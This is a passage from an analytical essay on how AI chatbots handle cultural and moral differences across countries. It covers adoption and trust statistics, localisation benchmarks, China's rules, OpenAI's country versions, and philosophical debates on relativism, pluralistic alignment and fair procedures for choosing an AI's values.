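The content changed as well. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Without the AI, an Indian participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with the AI focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and much of it would have suited any festival. People mostly kept their own choices, though. The proportion of Indians who wrote about Christmas was almost the same without the AI (three of 24) as with it (five of 36).

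This probably does not show a cost of mismatched values. Suggesting pizza to someone who loves biryani is a bad guess about local custom. GPT-4o adapted when the opening words made the Indian setting clear, so its main failing was treating writers as American by default. Correcting Indian English was not the whole explanation either, because the AI reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

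Agarwal and colleagues designed the email task to bring out deeper values, such as how much deference people show a boss. It is also the most formulaic of the four tasks, and GPT-4o's most common suggestions for it included "finds you well". If everybody accepts the same stock phrases, their emails will look alike whatever they think about authority. The researchers used a values questionnaire to confirm that the two groups of participants differed, which they did on eight of ten values. But the researchers didn't report whether the people furthest from American values changed their writing most.

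The Diwali essays come closest to a conflict of values, since leaving out the worship matters more to a devout writer than swapping one dish for another, but a writer who left it out may only have been in a hurry. The experiment therefore shows that mismatched customs and style disadvantaged the Indians, but leaves open whether mismatched values added to the disadvantage. The Indians still relied on the AI more than the Americans did, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The AI supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'.

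To separate custom from values, researchers could tell the AI that the writer is Indian and see which American features remain in the writing. The AI would probably stop mentioning pizza and Christmas. If the Indians' emails to their bosses still sounded American, and the writers disliked the emails when they reread them later, mismatched values would be a much better explanation.

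## AI systems used across borders: adoption, adaptation and state control

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Such early figures seemed to conflict with the idea that people avoid AI systems whose values differ from their own, since use should then be lowest in the societies least like the builders'.

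Levels of use are better than growth rates for comparing adoption between countries, because growth rates can mislead when the starting point is low. If use rises from 1% to 3% of people in a poor country and from 30% to 45% in a rich one, the poor country's growth rate is four times as high, but the gap widens from 29 percentage points to 42.

### Where people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. The estimates are based on anonymised data on the use of Microsoft's own software, adjusted for market share, internet access and population. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports a worldwide share of 17.8%. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. The United States, where ChatGPT was developed, was 21st with 31.3%. Gulf News'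 *What happens when AI adoption becomes structural?* reports that by the second quarter the share had reached 73.3% in the UAE and 18.8% worldwide.

The UAE, an Arab monarchy, uses AI at more than twice the American rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people will use AI that doesn't share their values. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, so we can learn little from the figure about how Emiratis react to American chatbots. The government has also promoted AI heavily. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi have access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and that government schools teach AI from kindergarten. Some of these users may use AI because they are required to, like the loan officer whose job requires applying the bank's scoring model.

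Further down the ranking, the pattern looks more favourable to the claim. Microsoft puts use at 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap has grown from 9.8 percentage points to 12.1 since the first half of 2025. But only 65.7% of people in the South are online, compared with 90.1% in the North. If the South had the North's internet access, and the people who came online used AI as much as those already there, its share would be about

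$$15.4\% \times \frac{90.1}{65.7} \approx 21.1\%.$$

That alone would close about half the gap, before accounting for differences in electricity, income or digital skills. Differences in values may explain some of the rest, but these figures don't show that they do.

The share of people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to better performance in local languages. On one standard test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese, 20 percentage points lower than in English. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. The newer models may also have picked up more Japanese attitudes from the extra Japanese text, but the simpler explanation for the growth is that they became more useful to people who read Japanese.

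The data are poorest where they would be most informative. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, whose governments are among those that disagree most with America's. Low use there could also reflect sanctions or blocked websites rather than people's reactions to a chatbot's values.

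### Trust without use, and use without trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found much more enthusiasm for AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| **Use AI regularly** | 58% | 80% |
| **Willing to trust AI** | 39% | 57% |
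| **Accept its use at least moderately** | 65% | 84% |
| **Have experienced or observed benefits** | 65% | 82% |

Trust was highest in Nigeria, at 79%, and lowest in Finland, at 25%, with the United States at 41%. Most surveys of the leading models suggest that they lean towards Western values. If so, and if people trusted whatever shares their values, the order would be closer to the reverse.

This survey evidence has limits. The question was about AI in general, so a respondent in China may have been thinking of a Chinese product. Respondents also answered online, which leaves out much of the population in a country like Nigeria. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, richer and university-educated people trust AI more, and these are the people an online survey reaches most easily. In emerging economies, 80% of respondents reported using AI regularly, more than five times Microsoft's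 estimate for the Global South. The two sources group countries differently and count different kinds of AI, but a gap this large suggests that the respondents were far from typical.

Comparing the same countries over time avoids some of these problems. In 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Employees' use of AI rose over the same period. In Japan, willingness to rely on AI fell from 43% to 21%, but the country was soon among those where use was growing fastest.

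Gillespie and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people have more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or ethics, and use it for what it does well. In terms of the two-route theory of trust, they trust its competence but have doubts about the motives behind it. Trust in its competence seems to be enough for most everyday purposes.

### What the spread of AI does to the claim

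If success is measured by use, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that shared values are necessary for it. The opposing sides in Washington used each other's models to fight each other, but most people who use a foreign chatbot have more ordinary reasons.

Price is one reason people adopt an AI system. Gillespie and colleagues found that most employees who use AI at work choose free public tools over ones their employer provides. Another reason is the lack of alternatives. The researchers suggest that people in emerging economies may see more benefit in AI because it fills gaps, for instance where doctors are scarce. Someone with no doctor nearby is choosing between a chatbot's cautious American advice and no advice.

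A third reason is that many uses involve few disputed values. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, a study of conversations with a free chatbot, found that schooling was the most common use in most countries, particularly poor ones. A student in Lagos and an engineer in San Francisco want the same answer to an algebra problem. OpenAI reports that three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Practical guidance can involve values, though, since it presumably includes questions such as how to discipline a child.

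These explanations are compatible with a narrower version of the claim. If nine in ten of a person's requests raise no disputed values, and the assistant suits them in half of the others, it serves them well 95% of the time and they will probably keep using it. But they might stop asking it about their marriage while still asking about algebra. Microsoft's measure would still count them as a user, because one use in the period is enough. National totals therefore can't show whether an assistant fails at the tasks where values matter.

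Records of conversations could show whether differences in values put people off. If they do, religion, marriage and raising children should make up a smaller share of conversations in countries whose values are further from the model's, after allowing for income and age. Privacy makes this difficult to test, and people in some countries may discuss these subjects less with anybody, but it would be a much better test than counting users.

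Adoption figures do not directly measure accuracy. The Japanese test scores at least show that a model can become more accurate for foreign users without anyone first matching its values to theirs. Steady use for schoolwork suggests that assistants are good enough for that purpose, but it does not show whether they are fit to advise on an arranged marriage.

Benefit is the hardest to judge. In emerging economies, 82% of respondents had seen benefits, compared with 65% elsewhere, which is the opposite of what we would expect if foreign values made the product worse. But respondents were reporting their own impressions, and they were mostly users. A bank's customers may never learn that a model assessed their loan application, so a survey of satisfied users will miss harm to them.

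### Adapting a system to a country

Builders and governments are already localising AI systems, meaning they change a system's behaviour to suit one country or culture, before they know whether mismatched values matter. There are three main ways to do this. A country can train its own model, mostly on text in its own language. A foreign builder can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Or someone can specify the country in a prompt.

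OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes localisation as covering local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms and values. Anyone who speaks a dialect can judge whether a model speaks it well, and a lawyer can check the model's answers against the law, but there is no comparable expert on a country's values because its people disagree about them.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) points out that people can define values for an individual, an organisation, a nation or the whole world, and that a system built to suit one of these may serve another badly. Its example is patients' autonomy, which in some cultures means giving each patient all the information and letting them decide, while in others the family usually takes part. A hospital assistant adapted to a country where families usually take part might involve them by default.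 That would suit most patients there but would be a serious mistake for a woman who doesn't want her parents to know about her pregnancy.

### How well prompts and local models work

The easiest way to adapt a model to a country is through the prompt. In their July 2026 benchmark, Wedgwood and colleagues tried stating the user's country, which barely helped. They also asked models to answer as if they were from a country, and to predict how someone from that country would answer.

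They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to the country's people. Let $B$ be the model's answer to the plain question in English, $R$ its answer after the prompt, and $H$ the spread of answers that people in the country gave. The score is

$$d(B,H) - d(R,H),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1. If 80% of a country chooses security over freedom, and a model that normally answers "freedom" switches to "security", the distance drops from 0.80 to 0.20 and the prompt scores 0.60. A negative score means that the model moved away from the people it was supposed to resemble. The averages across 13 countries, or combinations of country and language, were much smaller than in this example.

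| | User states their country | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the wording made almost no difference. Even so, it closed only about a fifth of the gap between GPT-5.4's answers and those of the people surveyed. Gemini scored slightly higher, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions, compared with almost 97% for GPT-5.4. Gemini often refused to answer, especially in Arabic, and the score leaves those questions out.

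The ranking of the prompts suggests that models hold more information about foreign values than they normally use. GPT-5.4 can guess fairly well what a Jordanian would say about religion, but its own answer hardly changes when a Jordanian is asking. This may be right, since a user who mentions Jordan hasn't asked for the average Jordanian's opinion. The ranking also suggests a method the benchmark didn't test, in which a builder has a model predict what people in a country want, checks the predictions with some of them, and uses the result as standing instructions.

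The checking would matter because the predictions were good on some subjects and poor on others. All four models improved most on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways. They did worse on trust in institutions and on democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents expressed. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentinians and Colombians are about science. The models seem to have learned countries' reputations better than the details of their people's views. Prompts helped most for Arab countries, India and China, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States, where people's answers are closer to the models' usual ones.

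Wedgwood and colleagues then tested three models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. These are the scores when each model had to predict a local person's answer.

| | Local model | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Qwen | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arabic (Jais)** | −0.022 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| **Russian (YandexGPT)** | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
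| **Hindi (Airavata)** | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.042 | 0.032 |

The foreign models outperformed the local ones in every comparison, though Airavata almost tied with Claude. The local models did better with other prompts. YandexGPT scored 0.020 when it answered as a Russian, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4's 0.012.

The test doesn't show that national models are pointless, because it mixes the effect of localisation with the effect of size. The versions of Jais and YandexGPT tested have about 8 billion parameters, while the Qwen model has 235 billion. A bigger problem is that the score measures improvement instead of closeness. A local model that starts 0.25 away from Egyptians' answers and stays there scores 0, while a foreign model that moves from 0.40 to 0.30 scores 0.10, even though it ends up further away. A fair test would compare the final distances. Still, the scoring method doesn't explain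 Jais's poor result, because its predictions of what Arabs would answer were further from Arabs' actual answers than its own plain answers in English were.

The safest conclusion is that building a model locally doesn't guarantee it will understand local people. Haslett and colleagues' results for Chinese models also suggest this.

### China's rules, at home and abroad

Some governments regulate the values a model expresses. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "socialist core values" and ban content that threatens state power or national unity. Builders whose services can sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

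The Chinese government wants to control what chatbots say about politics, while developers want permission to operate in China's huge market, and many of them also want customers abroad. It is much less clear what Chinese users want from the rules. Gillespie and colleagues found that over 80% of respondents in China were optimistic and excited about AI and only 43% were worried, but people can be excited about AI and still dislike restrictions on the subjects it can discuss. Users in mainland China also can't easily show a preference by switching to ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer it there.

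The Chinese government's views on politics appear to prevail in Chinese models, judging by how the models describe its opponents. On divorce and homosexuality, Chinese models lean towards American opinion, and neither the government's views nor the Chinese public's seem to prevail.

The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they don't require a Chinese builder to censor a product sold only in Brazil. But a builder that trains one model for all its markets may still sell a model abroad that answers as the Chinese version does. A foreign company has some protection if the builder publishes the model's parameters, as Alibaba does for many of its Qwen models. The company can then run the model on its own computers and retrain it, which gives the company the most influence over the model's answers, provided it knows what to look for.

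Wedgwood and colleagues' results hint at how a Chinese model performs abroad. Qwen scored −0.030 when predicting Canadians' answers, and its scores for Britons and Americans were also negative. Its errors were concentrated in questions about trust, democracy and corruption, subjects that Chinese regulators care about. Chinese rules may have caused these errors, but the results don't show that they did, since the other models also struggled with these subjects and countries. Qwen did much better with Arabic speakers, and beat Claude.

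Foreign governments that have restricted Chinese chatbots have mostly given reasons other than conflicting values. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek over its handling of personal data, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices on security grounds. A model that matched Australian values perfectly would have faced the same ban, so a system can fail abroad for reasons that the argument about shared values doesn't predict.

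### Country versions of ChatGPT

American builders are negotiating with foreign governments too, and OpenAI has published the rules it says it will follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes "red-line principles" that put human safety and human rights first. The company's February 2026 statement on localisation applies these principles to every use of its models, including versions made for governments. The principles prohibit, for example, using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation.

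OpenAI promises more for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may affect language or tone, but it can't change the substance or balance of the facts. If the law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must show the user what kind of information is missing and why. Anything added must also be marked.

Estonia is the easy case. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students there that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. The government wants an assistant that supports its schools, the students presumably want help with their schoolwork, and OpenAI wants to show that one global model can serve a small country. These aims hardly conflict in a chemistry lesson, but they might in a history lesson about the Soviet period, which some families in Estonia's Russian-speaking minority remember differently from the official account. An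 assistant that follows the curriculum would then give the state's account even where some of its users dispute it, much as a textbook does.

Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* reports that OpenAI is working with G42, a UAE AI conglomerate whose chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The project is expected to produce a fine-tuned ChatGPT that speaks the local Arabic dialect and may have content restrictions. Someone who worked on it told Semafor that the UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* adds that OpenAI chose fine-tuning because it was cheaper than training a new model.

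That hope seems to conflict with OpenAI's rule about facts. If a user asks about a jailed critic of the government and the law forbids an answer, ChatGPT can leave the answer out and say so. The user then knows there is something to look for elsewhere, which may not please a government that wants its own line to seem natural. The chatbot would have to change the balance of the facts to take the monarchy's side less noticeably, and the rule forbids that.

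How much the rule protects users may depend on who runs the service. The promise about facts covers what OpenAI itself supplies to consumers. If G42 ran the Emirati version, perhaps only the red lines would apply, and a one-sided answer about the ruling family might not cross any of them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company leaves customers so much room because it would be judging morality for everyone if its models obeyed only the instructions it thought good for society. But that restraint gives a government that becomes a customer some of the power that OpenAI gave up.

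So far, the government has the limits it wanted on what ChatGPT can say, even in the global version, which will remain available in the UAE but adapted to Emirati law. OpenAI wanted to tell users about the omissions, and they will be told if it keeps its promise. Residents' wishes are the least known, and "the country's values" are an especially poor guide to them because most residents are foreigners.

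Selling both versions would allow an unusually good test of the claim about shared values. If residents could choose freely, their choices would show whether they prefer a chatbot adapted to the state's values or one adapted mainly by its American builder. The dialect would complicate the result, because some people would choose the local version for its Arabic despite its politics. Researchers could avoid this problem by offering volunteers two versions that use the same dialect and differ only in their political restrictions.

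## What builders owe users whose values conflict

Disagreement between societies about values does not by itself show that a company should follow the values of the place where people use its chatbot. A company that agrees to a foreign government's request for a chatbot that follows local values could argue that nobody can prove their own values are correct, but it would still have to explain why that creates a duty to follow local ones.

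### Does disagreement make morality relative?

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie used moral disagreement to argue that there are no objective values. He knew that disagreement alone doesn't prove this, because scientists disagree too. But scientists usually disagree because their evidence is incomplete, while moral disagreements seem to follow people's ways of life. Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than the reverse. If so, we can explain their moral beliefs without supposing that they have detected moral facts.

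Mackie concluded that ordinary moral claims are false because they assume objective values, which he thought don't exist. Relativists start from similar observations but think moral claims can be true relative to a particular moral code. "Having several wives is wrong" might then be true relative to the morality of Oslo and false relative to that of a village in rural Senegal.

Critics reply that much of the disagreement isn't about basic values. The MIT and Bariloche teams' dispute over growth, for example, was mostly about resources and pollution. Mackie answered that people usually react to a practice directly, without deriving their reaction from a principle that everyone shares. Critics can also say that one side is mistaken. Slave owners profited from believing that slavery was acceptable, so their way of life explains how they came to be wrong. This shows that disagreement is compatible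 with moral facts, but it doesn't show that moral facts exist.

David Wong defends a more moderate relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). Wong thinks people developed morality to help them cooperate and live worthwhile lives. Several moralities can do this, including one centred on individual rights and one on community, but some can't. Wong rules out, for example, a morality that uses falsehoods to justify subordinating some people to others. So even a relativist can call a society's morality defective.

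Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) argue that values such as liberty and equality are real, that they can conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. This view, called value pluralism, differs from relativism, which Berlin rejected, because it holds that people can understand and criticise the values of other societies. Values can also conflict within one society, or for one parent who wants both to protect a teenager and to trust them.

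Universalism is the view that at least some moral claims hold for everyone, whatever their society believes. A pluralist can accept this, since forbidding everyone a few things still leaves many good ways to live.

None of these views implies that a builder should follow local values. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams pointed out that the popular form of relativism contradicts itself, because it combines the claim that right and wrong are always relative to a society with a universal rule that outsiders ought not to interfere. If right and wrong are relative, a company whose own society believes in spreading individual liberty would be right, by its own code, to ignore local values. Tolerance needs a different justification, such as the fact that people usually understand their own circumstances better than a distant company does.

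Universalism doesn't license builders to impose their own values either. Builders may be wrong about what the moral truths are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) adds that even a builder who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason. Being right also doesn't confer authority, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation would save a patient's life may still have no right to operate without consent. Gabriel concludes that the problem is political rather than metaphysical, and that builders need principles that people with different moralities can accept as fair.

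### Three communities and one chatbot

Suppose three equally large communities share a school chatbot and must decide what it does when a 15-year-old asks about contraception. Under policy P1, the chatbot answers fully and in confidence. Under P2, it gives basic facts and encourages the pupil to talk to a parent. Under P3, it gives no information and refers the pupil to their parents. Most parents in each community score the policies out of 10.

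| | A | B | C | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P1: full answer in confidence** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 | 0 |
| **P2: basic facts, talk to a parent** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| **P3: refer to parents** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

P1 has the highest average and also wins a vote, because A and C both prefer it. P2 wins under a rule that protects the worst-off group, because even its least satisfied community gives it a 5. If each community has its own version of the chatbot, A and C get P1 and B gets P3.

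The average means something only if a point is worth the same in every community. If each of B's points represents $k$ times as strong a feeling as a point from A or C, the totals become

$$\text{P1} = 20, \qquad \text{P2} = 11 + 6k, \qquad \text{P3} = 10k.$$

P1 is best when $k$ is below 1.5, P2 when it is between 1.5 and 2.75, and P3 when it is higher. A survey can't easily reveal $k$, because a parent can't answer higher than 10, however strongly they feel. Voting avoids this problem by ignoring strength of feeling. Protecting the worst-off, however, rewards exaggeration. If A's parents claimed that P2 was worth 0 to them, every policy would have a lowest score of 0 and the rule would no longer favour P2.

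Giving each community its own version can satisfy more families overall while taking away the policy some of them prefer. Suppose each community has 100 families, and 20 of them disagree with the majority. These dissenters want P1 in B and P3 in A and C. Separate versions give 240 of the 300 families their favourite policy, compared with 180 if everyone gets P1. But the 20 dissenting families in B, who would get P1 under the common policy, lose it when B gets its own version. Letting each family choose would satisfy all 300 sets of parents, but the pupil who asked the question would still have no say.

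### Following local values

Gabriel gives a practical argument for following local values. Shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate and keep their relationships stable, so a system that ignores them may do damage that its builder doesn't foresee. Another argument is that a system imposes nothing on a society's members if it follows principles of justice they endorse. Americans already judge algorithms by such principles when they criticise parole software for departing from their criminal justice system's idea of fairness.

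Majorities sometimes endorse oppression. Suppose most people in a country want a chatbot to alert a woman's male relatives when she asks how to get a divorce. She hasn't consented just because they support it. Gabriel argues that only a naive relativist could think that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how people use AI there.

Builders have good reason to be cautious about judging unfamiliar practices, such as arranged marriages that both partners accept. As a defender of local values can point out, foreigners have often condemned customs they didn't understand, and a company in California is badly placed to say which customs are oppressive. But this doesn't justify reporting the woman to her relatives, because the builder can tell what she wants from her decision to ask a chatbot instead of them.

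Builders also can't rely on local values when an exchange crosses a border. An assistant that helps an Indian supplier and an American buyer settle a complaint can't follow both countries' customs about how bluntly to speak. Gabriel expects this to matter more as AI becomes a global technology like the internet, whose basic design still affects users everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it.

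Local custom is a good default where nobody's serious interests are at stake, as with forms of address or what counts as a polite refusal, provided that users can change the default.

### A common minimum

The divorce case suggests setting limits that hold everywhere, but these are hard to justify to people who disagree about morality. Gabriel uses the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies could support the same principles for their own reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for these principles is human rights. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they regard rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have proved a good way to protect people. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western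 and Confucian thought.

However, the rights that people agree on most don't settle many of the questions builders face. Gabriel points out that rights not to suffer harm have wide support but rule out only certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give builders more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. In the school example, one parent could cite a child's right to health care against P3, and another could cite parents' right to guide their children against P1.

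Documents that endorse the same principles can also disagree about what those principles mean. Gabriel describes a review by Jobin and others of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these principles required. The largest share came from companies, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus.

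It is also unclear whether theories designed for governments apply to a company. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute among Rawls's readers. Some think his principles of justice cover only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others think they also cover private companies that affect people's lives profoundly enough. The second reading fits a company whose chatbot advises hundreds of millions of people, though users can stop using a chatbot more easily than they can leave a country.

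The vagueness matters less if the minimum is only a set of limits. A builder can refuse to help a government persecute people without deciding what to tell a teenager about contraception. But such a government is not part of the consensus, so the builder's refusal has to rely on the moral claim that persecution is wrong even where the authorities approve of it. Universalists accept such claims, and Wong's relativism also allows outsiders to reject some moralities. A builder that says it is merely following a worldwide consensus makes its position sound more neutral than it is.

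### One system, several sets of values

Beyond that minimum, a builder might avoid choosing between its users' values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should reflect the diversity of human values, and that training a model to fit the average preference treats real disagreement as noise. It describes three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

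The first is named after the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question instead of picking one. It might tell the pupil how contraception works, then explain why some families think teenagers should discuss it with their parents first. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a way to train even a single small model to do this. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to combine their answers.

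Deciding which answers count as reasonable is harder. Sorensen and colleagues include answers supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, and answers that a significant part of the population would agree with. In community B alone, 20% of families favour P1, while in all three communities together 60% do, so whoever chooses the population can decide whether a view is included. Including too wide a range of answers creates false balance, as when a model presents a fringe theory about vaccines alongside the medical evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could also report how much support each answer has.

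A steerable model adopts whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. Community B could then have a chatbot that reasons as most of its parents do. But *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a group's name is weak evidence of what its members think, and that naming a group in a prompt may trigger an exaggerated association. Training on a group's actual answers can also erase minority views. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges that its method treats a group's most common answer as the preferred one and rejects all others, even those chosen by a large minority.

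Distributional pluralism means a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. This is useful for predicting survey results. It would be absurd for the school chatbot, because the model would answer 60% of pupils in confidence and send the other 40% to their parents, regardless of what each pupil or family wanted.

To help minorities within groups, Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, proposes that communities write their own value profiles in a form software can read, and that users choose which profiles to activate in each situation. All profiles would have to stay within human rights and the law. Members who disagreed with their community could split off and write a new profile, as the 20 dissenting families in B might. The proposal is untested, and Mayer acknowledges that it could harden communities into "value-silos" and give large, rich groups an advantage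 over small ones. It also doesn't settle whether the parent or the pupil should control the profile on a family's computer.

Some decisions have a single outcome that everybody has to live with. Two neighbours can use chatbots with different religious views, but they have to rely on the same flood siren. Even a private conversation may affect someone else, as when a landlord asks which of two tenants to evict.

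This suggests that, within the common minimum, a builder can let users choose the values that govern their own affairs. But when people with conflicting values have to share an outcome, somebody must choose it, and the people affected have a claim to a fair process.

### Fair procedures

Voting is the most familiar fair procedure. Gabriel gives several arguments for letting people vote on the principles of an AI system. Voting treats them as equals, lets more of them live under rules they endorsed, and gives those rules a legitimacy they wouldn't have if a company had worked them out itself. Discussion before the vote may also improve the choice.

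However, a vote can fail to produce a winner. Suppose A ranks the school policies P1, P2, P3, while B ranks them P2, P3, P1 and C ranks them P3, P1, P2. Two communities prefer P1 to P2, two prefer P2 to P3, and two prefer P3 to P1, so every policy loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of mild-looking conditions.

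Voting also leads to a regress, because somebody must first decide who may vote and what is on the ballot, and a vote on those questions would raise them again. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, replies that no system for combining people's values will be perfect and that designing a good one is an art. This is a fair answer, since countries have the same problem and people can still tell a reasonable election from a rigged one.

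Rawls proposed another procedure, a thought experiment in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or even their own moral beliefs. This stops them from favouring themselves, but it doesn't settle how much risk they should take. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the total. In the school example, someone who might turn out to belong to any of the three communities would choose P2 if Rawls is right and P1 if Harsanyi is.

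### Testing the veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes five online studies of which principle people choose for an AI assistant. The studies had 2,508 participants in total, most of them living in the UK. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus for each tree. Participants chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some knew which field they had when they chose, while others found out only afterwards.

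In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helps the disadvantaged. In the two largest, with about 890 people each, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as those of people who knew their field. (If half of the people who knew their field had chosen it, odds 2.6 times as high would mean 72% behind the veil.) In the fifth study, participants saw charts of what each principle would do, but the principles were labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", with no descriptions. There was no clear effect, although a study with 235 participants could have missed a modest one.

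Weidinger and colleagues also assigned each person a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged could now earn more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's idea that people continue to endorse such choices on reflection. But many of the people who had known their field probably chose that principle because they were disadvantaged, and switched once they no longer were. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle.

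The researchers think that concern for fairness explains the choices better than caution does. In the first study, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness in their explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in their choices, compared with 6.5% for their attitude to risk. However, they explained their choices afterwards, and anyone who had just picked the principle about "the most disadvantaged" would be likely to mention fairness. In the fourth study, participants behind the veil still favoured the disadvantaged, even though they knew the other group members were computer programs. Since there was nobody else to be fair to, some of them may have been protecting themselves or following a habit.

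The experiment's main limitation for conflicts of values is that it hid people's fields but not their beliefs. All the participants wanted trees and disagreed only about who should get help. A devout parent can imagine having a worse field much more easily than not believing in God. The results therefore suggest that a veil could help people decide how an AI should share out its help, but they don't yet suggest that it could help people decide what a chatbot should say about contraception.

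### Asking which values are wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) tested a procedure for questions on which people's values conflict. The study recruited 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, and let each choose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made in their own lives.

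The interviews produced "values cards", which describe a value in enough detail to guide an answer. One participant wanted to encourage the girl to make her own choice, and another wanted to help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. Participants then read short stories, also by GPT-4, about somebody who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. By "wiser", the researchers meant that someone who had learned to choose by the new value would no longer need the old one in that situation. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

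Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had voted for a different one. The method also gave weight to relevant experience without choosing experts in advance. As more people took part, the value expressed most often by people who had considered an abortion rose in the ranking, whereas it slipped slightly under a simple vote count.

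These are impressive figures for such a divisive subject, but the procedure avoids part of the conflict. Letting the girl make her own choice and finding her a wise older person are compatible, so people on both sides can accept an answer that does both. They would still disagree about whether she should have the abortion, or whether the law should allow it. The researchers think many value conflicts are illusory because slogans hide the underlying values. That is sometimes true, but someone who thinks abortion kills a person may regard that belief as their central objection rather than a slogan.

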